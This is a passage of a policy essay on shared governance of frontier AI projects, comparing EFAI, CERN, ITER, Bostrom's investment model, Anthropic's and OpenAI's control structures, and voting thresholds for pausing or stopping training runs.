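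The first phase has more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of initial funding over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and the American chipmaker AMD. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, on public computers for five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

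The public computing time equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. If each were an Nvidia H100, a common chip since 2023, working at 40 per cent of its top speed, a year's allocation would allow one training run of about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. MAGIC would ban a run of that size outside its own site, while Intelsat for AGI would allow it without requiring permission. EFAI will presumably divide the time among many experiments, so its largest training run would be much smaller.

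### From two governments to seven

France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, and ministers from 23 other EU countries attended, according to the German Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*. That month the two governments and the Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative, meant to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world.

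They planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. In January, *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the date was late March. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the organisers had still not settled the funding, location or leadership. On 17 July the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) was still working out which legal entities would run the initiative, and expected a third country to join by the end of the summer.

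The initiative launched about eight months late, with seven states instead of three and "Future" instead of "Frontier" in its name. The delay is only weak evidence that joint control is slow, because raising €800 million and bringing in five more governments would take time under any voting rule.

### What the law settles and what the founders have not published

At least part of EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or EDIC, a legal body through which EU countries can run a digital project together. The consortium still needs approval, which the Commission has promised to speed up. The EU created EDICs in its 2022 Digital Decade decision and requires each one to include at least three member states. That may be why France and Germany were looking for a third partner in July.

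The same decision sets some of the rules. An assembly of members controls the budget and appoints the director. A state can vote only if it contributes money or something else of value. Companies can join, but the states together must hold a majority of the votes, however much the companies pay. The Commission attends without a vote, though it can veto decisions about activities that central EU programmes help to fund.

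Companies have promised most of the announced money, but under the majority rule, Schwarz Digits and AMD could not outvote the governments in the consortium. If the laboratory is a separate legal entity, the rule would not automatically apply to its board.

The members write the remaining rules into the consortium's statutes, and EFAI's founders do not appear to have published any statutes. They have not said how many votes each state will have, which decisions will need more than a simple majority, whether the companies will vote, how deadlocks will be broken, who will hold the model weights, or who can stop a training run. EFAI has an advisory committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of a Polish research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

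An EDIC can give politicians a large role. For a separate project involving the French AI company Mistral, Germany's digital ministry, BMDS, describes an EDIC board that French and German ministers would chair. EFAI's founders could also have ministers chair its board, or they could leave most decisions to the director and the scientists.

### Two more ambitious designs

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, had already designed a larger institution. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a Member Representative Board to guard the institution's mission. Two independent boards of experts would advise it, one on whether the work still serves that mission and the other on scaling up and deploying models. Member countries would keep ultimate control. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

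The experts would therefore have no veto. If the deployment board thought a model was dangerous, the governments could still release it. Publishing the board's advice would at least make it embarrassing for them to ignore a warning.

CFG would set the institution up as a joint undertaking, an EU body in which the Commission works with states or companies. One example is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys Europe's public supercomputers. According to its *AI Factories*, its board consists of the Commission, 38 participating states and three private members. The Commission often holds half the votes in such bodies. If CFG wanted the member countries to have the final say, it would need a different split, whereas an EDIC already gives them a majority.

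The Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others published in November 2025, proposes a coalition that extends beyond the EU, in which countries unable to match the United States or China alone would pool their resources. A coalition spread over several continents would have more talent and money than EFAI. But it could not rely on EU courts or an existing legal form, so its members would have to negotiate their own rules for voting, exit and settling disputes.

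The phrase "CERN for AI" is disputed. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* accuses the Commission of using the name for much weaker schemes, and calls for a coalition of EU countries and like-minded partners to build a real pan-European research centre. The complaint has some basis. OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) describes an initiative under the Commission's Apply AI Strategy that would largely coordinate existing research, supercomputers and safety testing. EFAI is closer to CERN because it would have its own laboratory.

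### One country, one vote at CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had 25 member states in 2025. Each has one vote in the governing Council, whether it pays about a fifth of the budget, as Germany does, or less than 1 per cent. Most decisions need a simple majority, while the budget and the choice of director-general need two-thirds. New members need unanimous approval. Contributions are based on national income, but no country has to pay more than 25 per cent of the budget.

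If all 25 members vote, nine can defeat a budget. The nine smallest contributors together pay well under a tenth of CERN's income, so they formally have great power over money that comes mostly from others. In practice, the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can, and the large contributors have more influence than their single votes suggest.

The approval of the Large Hadron Collider shows how this works. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members were ready to approve it. Germany and Britain withheld their approval because they thought France and Switzerland should pay extra for the benefits of hosting the laboratory. The Council left the vote open instead of overriding two of its main funders. It approved the collider that December, after the hosts offered to contribute more and the managers agreed to build it more cheaply.

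An earlier deadlock at CERN ended because of a new proposal that no voting rule would have produced. In the late 1960s several countries wanted to host CERN's next large accelerator, and in 1968 Britain declined to take part. John Adams, the British engineer in charge of the project, then proposed building it beside the existing laboratory, which was cheaper and avoided a choice among the rival sites. The Council agreed in February 1971, by which time Britain had rejoined the project.

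CERN's members also have less to fear from each other than the members of an AI project would. The founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so no member can shut the others out of a discovery. EFAI likewise promises open science, but CFG wants the European laboratory to do security-sensitive research that spies would try to steal. If EFAI does such research, its members will have to decide who may see the results, a question that CERN mostly avoids.

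### What delayed ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Its 2006 agreement requires unanimity for a list of important decisions, including the appointment of the director-general. On other matters the members try to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote, with votes weighted by contribution, much as Intelsat weighted votes by use.

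The European Union pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost, and each of the other members pays about 9 per cent. They contribute mostly finished parts instead of cash, because every government wanted its own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor. For example, Europe is making five of the nine sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, and South Korea is making the other four.

The project originally planned to switch the machine on in 2016. Under the schedule it announced in 2024, research will start in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039.

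There is good evidence that shared control caused some of the delay. In 2013 an outside review led by William Madia, an experienced American laboratory director, found weak management and slow decisions. The director-general was responsible for the machine but had little authority over the seven national agencies that ordered its parts. Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in 2015, obtained a reserve fund for design changes and a board on which he and the agency heads could settle problems. Both reforms moved decisions away from negotiations between governments.

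But the project also missed its next target, for reasons that had less to do with voting. The pandemic slowed deliveries, cooling pipes cracked, and the edges of some vessel sections did not match the design closely enough to be welded. Large scientific machines built by a single government also run late. The National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory in California, opened about seven years late and cost roughly three times its first estimate.

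Dividing the manufacturing probably did more harm than the Council's voting rule, though the two are connected because governments consented to the project partly in return for that work. EFAI could face a milder version of the problem. Its founders are contributing time on public computers, which may have different chips, software and waiting lists, and a large training run cannot easily be split among them. CFG recommends mixed-nationality teams to help move resources to the best projects. Cash contributions would be simpler still, but national governments already own the computers and may find it easier to give computing time.

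ITER's structure also makes it hard to remove a member. Russia had observer status at CERN, which let their cooperation agreement lapse in November 2024, after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia remained a full member of ITER and kept supplying large components.

### Consensus and the states that pay

CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* advises the European laboratory to avoid consensus-based governance, citing "cautionary tales of earlier European ventures". It recommends boards that mix technical and political members and can act quickly. ITER offers some support for this advice. Speed also matters more in AI than in fusion, because another group may publish a result while the laboratory spends a year approving the experiment.

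Governments still have good reasons to want a veto. They have to justify the spending to their voters, and they can't easily recover the money if the laboratory moves in a direction they oppose. France and Germany started EFAI, so the smaller founders may worry about paying for a Franco-German project. Germany may worry that smaller countries could outvote it on how to spend a budget to which it contributes more than they do.

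Both fears are reasonable, because the result depends heavily on the rule. The table applies four possible rules to EFAI's seven founders, though EFAI has announced none of them. The weighted votes use the size of each economy in 2024, which gives Germany about 37 per cent, France 25, Italy 19, the Netherlands 10, Poland 7, Finland 2 and Luxembourg less than 1.

| Rule | Smallest group that can block | Smallest group that can decide |
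|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any one state | All seven |
| One vote each, two-thirds needed | Any three states | Any five, even without Germany and France |
| Weighted votes, two-thirds needed | Germany alone | Germany and France with Italy, the Netherlands or Poland |
| Two-thirds of states and of weighted votes | Germany alone | Five states, such as Germany, France and any three others |

Under the weighted rule, Luxembourg's vote could never change a result. Under the equal rule, five countries with less than two-fifths of the combined economy could bind the other two. The last rule protects the smaller states as a group but gives only Germany an individual veto.

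Dropping consensus therefore means choosing which states can be outvoted. CERN avoids this problem by combining majority voting with a strong habit of seeking agreement, and its members can leave. Spain withdrew in 1969 over the cost and rejoined in 1983. EFAI's members could probably adopt a similar arrangement, since each will keep its own national AI programme, much as Belgium's regions and communities keep working when the federal parties disagree.

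The case for vetoes is stronger when a government could lose something it cannot get back, as it might if outvoted on releasing a dangerous model or giving an army access to it. A government outvoted on which experiment to fund loses some money, and CFG's advice is more convincing for decisions of that kind.

### Whether Europe should be building a laboratory at all

People who want binding limits on AI have a different objection to a CERN for AI. The most dangerous models are likely to come from American or Chinese companies, and a European laboratory would have no right to inspect their data centres or stop their training runs. It might even become another competitor in the race. On this view, governments should spend their limited money and diplomatic effort on an inspectorate, closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) than to CERN.

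In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues warned that an international laboratory for AI safety could draw researchers away from the companies building the most advanced models. The laboratory might also struggle to get access to those models, because the companies would want to protect their secrets.

The July declaration from the Franco-German Ministerial Council gives the objection some support. France and Germany promised to strengthen Europe's frontier AI with computing power, talent and investment. They also agreed that their two national institutes would exchange knowledge and best practices on safety, but they gave neither institute the power to inspect or halt anything.

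But the two aims do not have to compete. Finland, Germany and the Netherlands helped to found EFAI after signing the September call for an international institution to help verify safety standards. EFAI's €1 billion is also small compared with what the largest AI companies spend, so it is unlikely to speed up the race much. And inspectors need to understand what they are inspecting. Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has trained IAEA inspectors since 1980, and governments that have never trained a large model may have trouble checking someone else's. EFAI could supply some people with that experience if its founders make this part of its job, but they have not yet announced that they will.

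## Shared control involving AI companies

EFAI would be a new laboratory under several governments, but private companies train the most capable AI models today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), would leave AI development with companies and let people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host country, which he mostly assumes is the United States, would set the safety rules. He would welcome investment from rival powers but limit any one country to perhaps 20 per cent of the shares. Intelsat for AGI, by contrast, lets companies invest but gives votes only to governments.

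Bostrom thinks his model's main advantage is that it could start now. Company law already exists, whereas a treaty might take years, and investors would supply money that governments might struggle to find. He also expects rich and powerful shareholders to resist any attempt to seize the company.

### A veto for the company and a veto for its host

The model includes what Bostrom calls a "dual veto". A powerful new system would reach the public only if the company chose to release it and the host government allowed it. In a state-run project, the government's decision would be enough.

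The two vetoes are very unequal. The Defense Production Act lets the American government make a company put government orders first, and the company has no similar way to compel the government. Bostrom would therefore ask the United States to promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell. A later Congress could repeal a law containing those promises, so he also suggests a physical safeguard.

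Several foreign countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the company's American data centres, which would keep running only if enough messages arrived. With nine keyholders and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to shut the data centres down. Unlike the kill switches in Intelsat for AGI, this arrangement specifies how many governments must act together. But its purpose is narrower, because the countries would use it to protect their investment.

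### Whether foreign shareholders gain control

If every share carried one vote, three governments that each owned 20 per cent could outvote everyone else. But Bostrom also suggests several classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, while the others might go only to founders, key partners and citizens of countries that accept a common set of AI rules. Suppose such a company had a million shares:

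| Class | Shares | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 vote each) | 900,000 | 90% | 31% |
| B (10 votes each) | 99,000 | 9.9% | 34% |
| C (1,000 votes each) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 35% |

A government that bought 200,000 Class A shares would receive 20 per cent of the profits and about 7 per cent of the votes.

Even a majority of the votes would give investors limited control, because shareholders normally elect directors and approve mergers but don't vote on training runs or releases. The United States can also restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information on national security grounds, as it does with defence contractors. Bostrom concedes that the government might stop the company from selling its best systems abroad. A Japanese pension fund could then earn money from a model that Japanese companies were not allowed to use.

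He still considers the model fairer than an American national project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of humanity. His measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He puts it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, and at 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally. This is a reasonable way to compare how profits would be distributed, but a much weaker way to compare influence, because it assumes that votes follow shares.

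### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Outside investors can now buy shares in a leading AI developer, much as Bostrom wanted, but they cannot outvote its founders.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes classes of shares with different voting rights. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which earns nothing but carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, and its trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company. Employees have a class of shares with votes on a few matters. Business partners, including Amazon and Google, mainly hold non-voting shares.

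| Decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Choosing four of the seven directors | The trust |
| Choosing the other three | The founders |
| Most other shareholder votes | The founders |
| Daily management and strategy | Executives, under the board |

The founders have their own rule for breaking deadlocks. If no majority of them agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A divided group therefore leaves the decision to the public investors, which gives the founders a good reason to settle. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, each founder could give away 98 per cent of their stock and keep a say in how the share is voted.

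The trust's power is less secure than its four seats suggest. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them.

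The trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board shortly before the company went public. One of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The chief executive could break a tie.

### Who could stop a release

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) could not tell from the prospectus who would have the final word on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told him he had seen no explicit rule that management must defer to the board. Before the share sale, Anthropic had to give the trust advance warning of any transfer of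 a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gave the trust time to object through its directors, but no veto of its own.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a clearer rule. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The foundation also appoints and removes all of the company's directors. But the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model, so the committee must intervene to change that decision. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair does not, which makes him somewhat more independent of the business.

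OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying on formal powers. Its board had the authority to dismiss Altman and did so on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A review found that he was dismissed because of a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety. Even so, staff at a joint AI project could probably overturn a vote by its members in the same way, by threatening to leave.

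### Microsoft, OpenAI and the arrival of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but only to what it developed before AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how that condition changed. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built AGI, so OpenAI could end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had.

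In 2023, the companies reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but somebody would still have had to judge how much a system could earn.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights, its future share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods if the panel had confirmed AGI, though the research access would have ended by 2030 anyway. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. It would also have kept its rights to the model weights, because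 the research rights that could expire early did not cover them.

OpenAI stood to gain financially from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so it made sense to give the question to outsiders. It was also a single, defined question, like the one the Brčko arbitrators settled in Bosnia. But the panel could only confirm or reject a declaration, and OpenAI decided when to make one. The announcement left out who would choose the experts and what would happen if they disagreed.

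The two companies revised the deal again on 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The companies had replaced a judgement that experts might dispute with fixed dates. Members of a joint project could do the same for payments and licences, but they would still have to judge whether a model is safe to release.

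None of these agreements gave Microsoft joint control of OpenAI. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of the company after the October 2025 deal, but the foundation still chose the directors.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its charter, published in 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. The parties would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The aim was to prevent a final race in which nobody had time for safety work.

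Willison found the charter's wording unchanged in April 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the promise since. But the promise is hard to enforce because OpenAI judges whether the rival is responsible enough, how close it is to AGI and what counts as assistance. The rival has no right to demand help. The promise also seems to be written for a race with one clear leader, and it does not specify which project OpenAI should assist if two or three are equally close.

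The April revision probably removed one practical obstacle. OpenAI might have needed Microsoft's permission to hand a model to a competitor while Microsoft's rights were exclusive.

Even if OpenAI kept its word, it would lend its staff or computers to another company's project without getting a vote there, so the two companies would not share control. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic makes no comparable offer in its filing. It will accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but it wants its other proposals for pacing frontier development to apply to the whole industry.

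### Merging the laboratories

A merger would remove the competition altogether. OpenAI's directors approached Anthropic about one in November 2023, after dismissing Altman, but Anthropic turned them down.

Bostrom writes that the United States could bring about a merger by waiving competition law so that a favoured company could buy its rivals, or by licensing only that company to develop AGI. He takes no position on whether the safety argument for a monopoly, which MAGIC also relies on, outweighs the faster progress and lower prices that competition usually brings.

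The merged company would follow ordinary corporate rules. The owners of the old laboratories might hold its shares, but the laboratories would have no separate vetoes. No published plan seems to merge several laboratories and give each a continuing vote on training or release.

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger. The four directors chosen by the trust could therefore block one if they voted together, and so could the founders, which gives the two groups something close to a mutual veto over mergers.

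The voluntary commitments AI companies made at the White House in September 2026 are much more modest. They set common standards but create no joint control, so each company still decides what to train and release.

### Breaking a deadlock between equal partners

Two companies can share control without merging by forming a joint venture, a separate company that each of them half owns. Neither can outvote the other, so their contract usually sets out steps for resolving disagreements. The managers first refer the dispute to the parent companies' chief executives, who may have thirty days to settle it. If they can't, a mediator may try to help, or an arbitrator may give a binding ruling. As a last resort, one partner buys the other out.

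The oil company TNK-BP went through most of this. BP and a group of Russian billionaires set it up in 2003, each side holding half the shares. By 2008 they were fighting over who should run the company, and its American chief executive, Robert Dudley, left Russia. The owners agreed to add independent directors. In 2011 BP tried to make a separate deal with the state oil company Rosneft, and the billionaires used a court injunction and arbitration to stop it. The arbitrators could hold BP to its contract but not make the partners work together. Rosneft bought out both sides in 2013 for about $55 billion.

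Some contracts have a buy-out rule known as Russian roulette, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses to buy or sell at that price. Suppose both partners think half of the venture is worth $50 billion. If the first names $40 billion, the second can buy a half for $10 billion less than it is worth, and if the first names $60 billion, the second can sell for $10 billion more. The first partner therefore has a reason to name $50 billion. But if the second partner can raise only $30 billion, the first can name $31 billion, and the second has to sell for $19 billion less than its half is worth. The rule is fair only between partners with similar access to money, so it would not be fair between the United States and New Zealand.

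Model weights create another problem because, unlike an oilfield, they can be copied. A partner that sells its share of an AI venture might be able to keep the whole model, and the buyer would struggle to prove it. Equal votes don't protect technology from copying. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through Urenco, under a committee of governments that had to be unanimous. A few years later A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

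Escalation would still work for an AI venture, since it doesn't require anyone to give up the weights, but it might take too long in an emergency. Arbitration would be most useful before anyone had a private copy of the model. An arbitrator could order the partners to keep the model locked until it passed an agreed test. Once a partner had copied it, compliance with an order to delete the copy would be hard to verify, and compensation would not undo the harm. Full arbitration often takes a year or more, though some arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator who rules within about two weeks.

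A forced buy-out is the worst fit for a project meant to stop any one member from controlling AGI, because it leaves a single owner. Since a model can be copied, the partners could instead separate and each keep it. Microsoft already has something like this arrangement. It may use OpenAI's models through 2032, and the 2025 agreement freed it to pursue AGI on its own. Such a split avoids a fight over who gets the model, but it leaves two developers racing from the same starting point. A partner that can leave with a copy also has less reason to compromise.

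## Which power-sharing rules fit a joint AI project

A partner that lost an important vote in a joint AI project might leave with a copy of the model and carry on alone. Neither community in Cyprus had this option, because it could not copy a working state.

Competitors would matter more to a joint AI project than they do to a power-sharing government. Belgium went 541 days without a new federal government, but no rival state was poised to overtake it during that time. If the partners in an AI project argued for three months over a release, an outside laboratory might publish something better before they agreed.

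Some members would be far stronger than others. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If the project split, the United States could continue the work but most of its partners could not, which weakens any veto they hold over it. The American lead may not last, because power grids, permits and local opposition increasingly constrain construction in the United States while China tries to catch up.

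Delaying a model for two more months of testing protects everyone if it has a dangerous flaw, but can do harm if defenders need it to fix software that attackers are already exploiting. Some errors, such as leaking the model's weights, also cannot be reversed the way a parliament can repeal a bad law.

The record of divided states is therefore a poor guide to whether AI partners would stay together, but a better one to how voting rules work among members who distrust each other, because much of how those rules work is arithmetic.

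### Why vetoes protect the existing course

In the standard account of vetoes, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defined a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Change becomes harder as veto players increase in number, as their preferences diverge, and as each becomes more united internally.

Suppose a project tests every model for six months before release, and each member wants the rule as close as possible to its own ideal. Member A would like two months and member B four. Both would accept any period between two and six months, so they can agree on a shorter one. If member C joins and wants nine months, it will reject anything shorter than six, and A and B will reject anything longer. The rule then stays at six months, although no member thinks six is right.

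A fourth member that wanted three months would change nothing, because its preference lies between A's and B's. So counting vetoes is not enough, and a project could safely give one to a member that broadly agrees with the others. Each member's internal unity also matters, because a divided government may contain a majority for several different compromises.

In later work, Tsebelis treats every new policy as a departure from an earlier one. In a parliament, the earlier policy is usually a law that stays the same until someone changes it, but in an AI project it might be a training run that makes the model more capable every day. If the members can't agree on a change, the run continues and the danger may grow.

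A veto can have opposite effects depending on the default rule. If the rule is "stop unless approved", a member can use a veto to prevent a training run, but if the rule is "continue unless stopped", the member can use the same veto to prevent anyone from ending one.

### Nine members who make mistakes

To see how much the default matters, suppose a project has nine members, and each decides for itself whether a proposed step is safe. Each member wrongly rejects a safe step 10 per cent of the time and wrongly accepts a dangerous one 30 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, and the rates are only illustrative.

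If each of nine members independently votes yes with probability p, the chance of exactly k yes votes is C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k), where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from nine. If each member has a 0.9 chance of voting yes on a safe step, the step passes under unanimity with probability 0.9^9, or 39 per cent. Under a six-vote rule, its chance of passing is the sum of the chances of six, seven, eight and nine yes votes.

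| Rule | A safe step goes ahead | A dangerous step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop unless all nine approve | 39% | 0.002% |
| Stop unless eight approve | 77% | 0.04% |
| Stop unless seven approve | 95% | 0.4% |
| Stop unless six approve | 99% | 2.5% |
| Continue unless six vote to stop | Over 99.9% | 27% |
| Continue unless all nine vote to stop | Over 99.9% | 96% |

Unanimity is the safest rule in the table when members must approve a step and the most dangerous when they must stop one.

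Each additional vote required also blocks more safe steps for every dangerous one it stops. If one proposed step in ten is dangerous, raising the requirement from six votes to seven blocks about 19 safe steps for every dangerous one. Going from seven to eight blocks about 400, and going from eight to nine blocks more than 8,000. A government might accept losing 400 safe steps to avoid a catastrophe, but it would prefer unanimity only if it thought one mistake was worse than losing 8,000.

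These figures depend heavily on members making independent errors, but real members would often read the same test results, perhaps from the company that built the model. Suppose that half the time all nine follow one shared report, which is wrong as often as a single member would be. A dangerous step then passes 15 per cent of the time under unanimity and 16 per cent under the six-vote rule. But unanimity passes only 64 per cent of safe steps, while the six-vote rule passes 95 per cent. Unanimity therefore loses nearly all its safety advantage and still blocks about a third of the safe steps that the six-vote rule would allow.

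Even if the members relied on a shared report only one time in ten, unanimity would let through 3 per cent of dangerous steps instead of 0.002 per cent. A second testing team with its own methods would probably add more safety than a higher voting threshold.

### Stopping easily and restarting with more votes

The project also needs a rule for halting a run that has already started. If any one of the nine members can halt it, false alarms will stop 61 per cent of safe runs. If it takes two members, the figure is 23 per cent, and with three it is 5 per cent. A three-member rule would still stop 99.6 per cent of dangerous runs, so three looks like a good threshold.

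Three votes out of nine would be too few for a permanent ban. Suppose one run in ten is dangerous. If exactly three members vote to stop a run, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, because the other six looked and saw nothing wrong. If four vote to stop it, the chance rises to 52 per cent.

This is a reason to set different thresholds for pausing and restarting a run. Three of the nine members could pause a run for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, after which restarting it would take six votes. If only the original three still objected, the other six could resume the run, but a fourth objector would keep it paused. Without the fixed period, the six could overrule the three the same afternoon.

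Repeated votes weaken both protections. If members reviewed a safe run every month and their errors were independent from month to month, there would be a 48 per cent chance of at least one false halt in a year. If they voted every month on restarting a dangerous run, there would be a 26 per cent chance of it winning six votes at least once in a year. Pauses should therefore be short, and a second restart vote should require new evidence.

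The main objection to easy stopping is the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but can each act alone. The most optimistic person decides, so the group acts too often. In one version of the model, a single person would take a harmful action about 16 per cent of the time, but with four people the chance that someone takes it is about half. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

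When any one member can block an action, the unilateralist's curse makes blocking too likely. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the UN Security Council, some of which may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. They suggest majority voting as one remedy, because a single extreme judgement cannot decide the outcome. In their model with five people, it did almost as well as perfect knowledge. By that reasoning, stopping a run should take five of the nine votes instead of three.

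But a majority rule would let 10 per cent of dangerous runs continue, compared with 0.4 per cent under the three-vote rule. If a pause delays work by two weeks and a model's escape can't be reversed, some excess caution is justified. The unilateralist's curse is a much stronger objection to a kill switch that one frightened government could use alone, or to a pause that lasts until everyone agrees to end it.

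The example also assumes that members vote honestly. A member whose own AI programme was falling behind might call for a pause so that it could catch up, and any threshold would apply equally to that call and to one made out of real concern.

### Limited vetoes and delays

Northern Ireland's parties could originally use their veto on any subject. An AI project could limit vetoes to a short list of decisions that are irreversible or might give one member control. The list might cover sharing the weights, giving an army access to the model, changing the model's values and amending the voting rules. Hiring, budgets and ordinary experiments would need only a simple majority.

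Limiting vetoes to a list of subjects doesn't stop members from using them as leverage. In Cyprus, Turkish Cypriot members used the veto on taxes to press for jobs. Members will also argue over what belongs on the list. A developer could split one large training run into two smaller ones to avoid a veto, so the rule would have to count related runs together.

Strong vetoes tend to attract attempts to remove them. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied institutions such as upper houses that can block laws outright. Reformers were more likely to weaken or abolish those that tightly constrained governments, unless the two houses consistently had a similar party makeup. Denmark, for instance, no longer has an upper house. A narrow veto may last longer than a broad one because the majority has less reason to get rid of it.

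Belgium's alarm bell gives a minority a delay instead, and the AI equivalent is the two-week pause. The pause works well for the release of a new model, which stays locked while the members argue, but it works for a model already in use only if it suspends that use. The project should also allow only one delay per decision, because Belgium's French speakers gained almost two and a half years by using a slower procedure in one assembly after another.

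A delay is most useful if members spend it gathering independent evidence, because members who reread the same report will probably repeat their mistake.

### Shares that can change

Cyprus and Lebanon suggest that an AI project should not fix its members' shares of power permanently. Getting the favoured side to honour a revision clause is harder than writing one. Horowitz argues that majorities accept guarantees for minorities only when they are temporarily weak, and want to escape them once they recover. Minorities strong enough to win such guarantees will not normally let them expire. He attributes one exception, South Africa's interim constitution of 1994, to unusual conditions.

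In an AI project, the favoured member may be the strongest one, as the United States would be in Intelsat for AGI. The founding agreement should therefore set a fallback that the favoured member likes less than a reasonable compromise. For example, members could have equal votes on major decisions until they agree on new shares. The United States might refuse to sign such an agreement, but its partners would then at least learn before joining how temporary the arrangement was.

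The project could also use a formula to recalculate each member's votes every two years. If the formula counted members' computing power, it would reward countries for building more of it outside the project. Basing votes on contributions to the project would reward cooperation, though richer members would still gain the most.

Horowitz thinks that, without an agreed procedure, a stalemate is most likely to end through an unpredictable crisis that makes it intolerable. He notes that such moments leave little time to deliberate. In an AI emergency, the parties might have only days.

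### Arbiters who settle facts

The Brčko arbitration is a better model for an AI project than Bosnia's High Representative, because both sides had agreed to submit one defined question to arbitrators. Members of the project could similarly ask a panel whether a model had passed an agreed test or whether a training run had exceeded its limit. They would be less likely to let the panel decide how much risk to accept, since that is a political choice.

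The panel would need a way to check the facts without copying the weights. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), this is achievable for AI in data centres within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose hardware in data centres to record what the chips do. Each side would also verify a separate data centre, whose computers could check those records without revealing their private contents.

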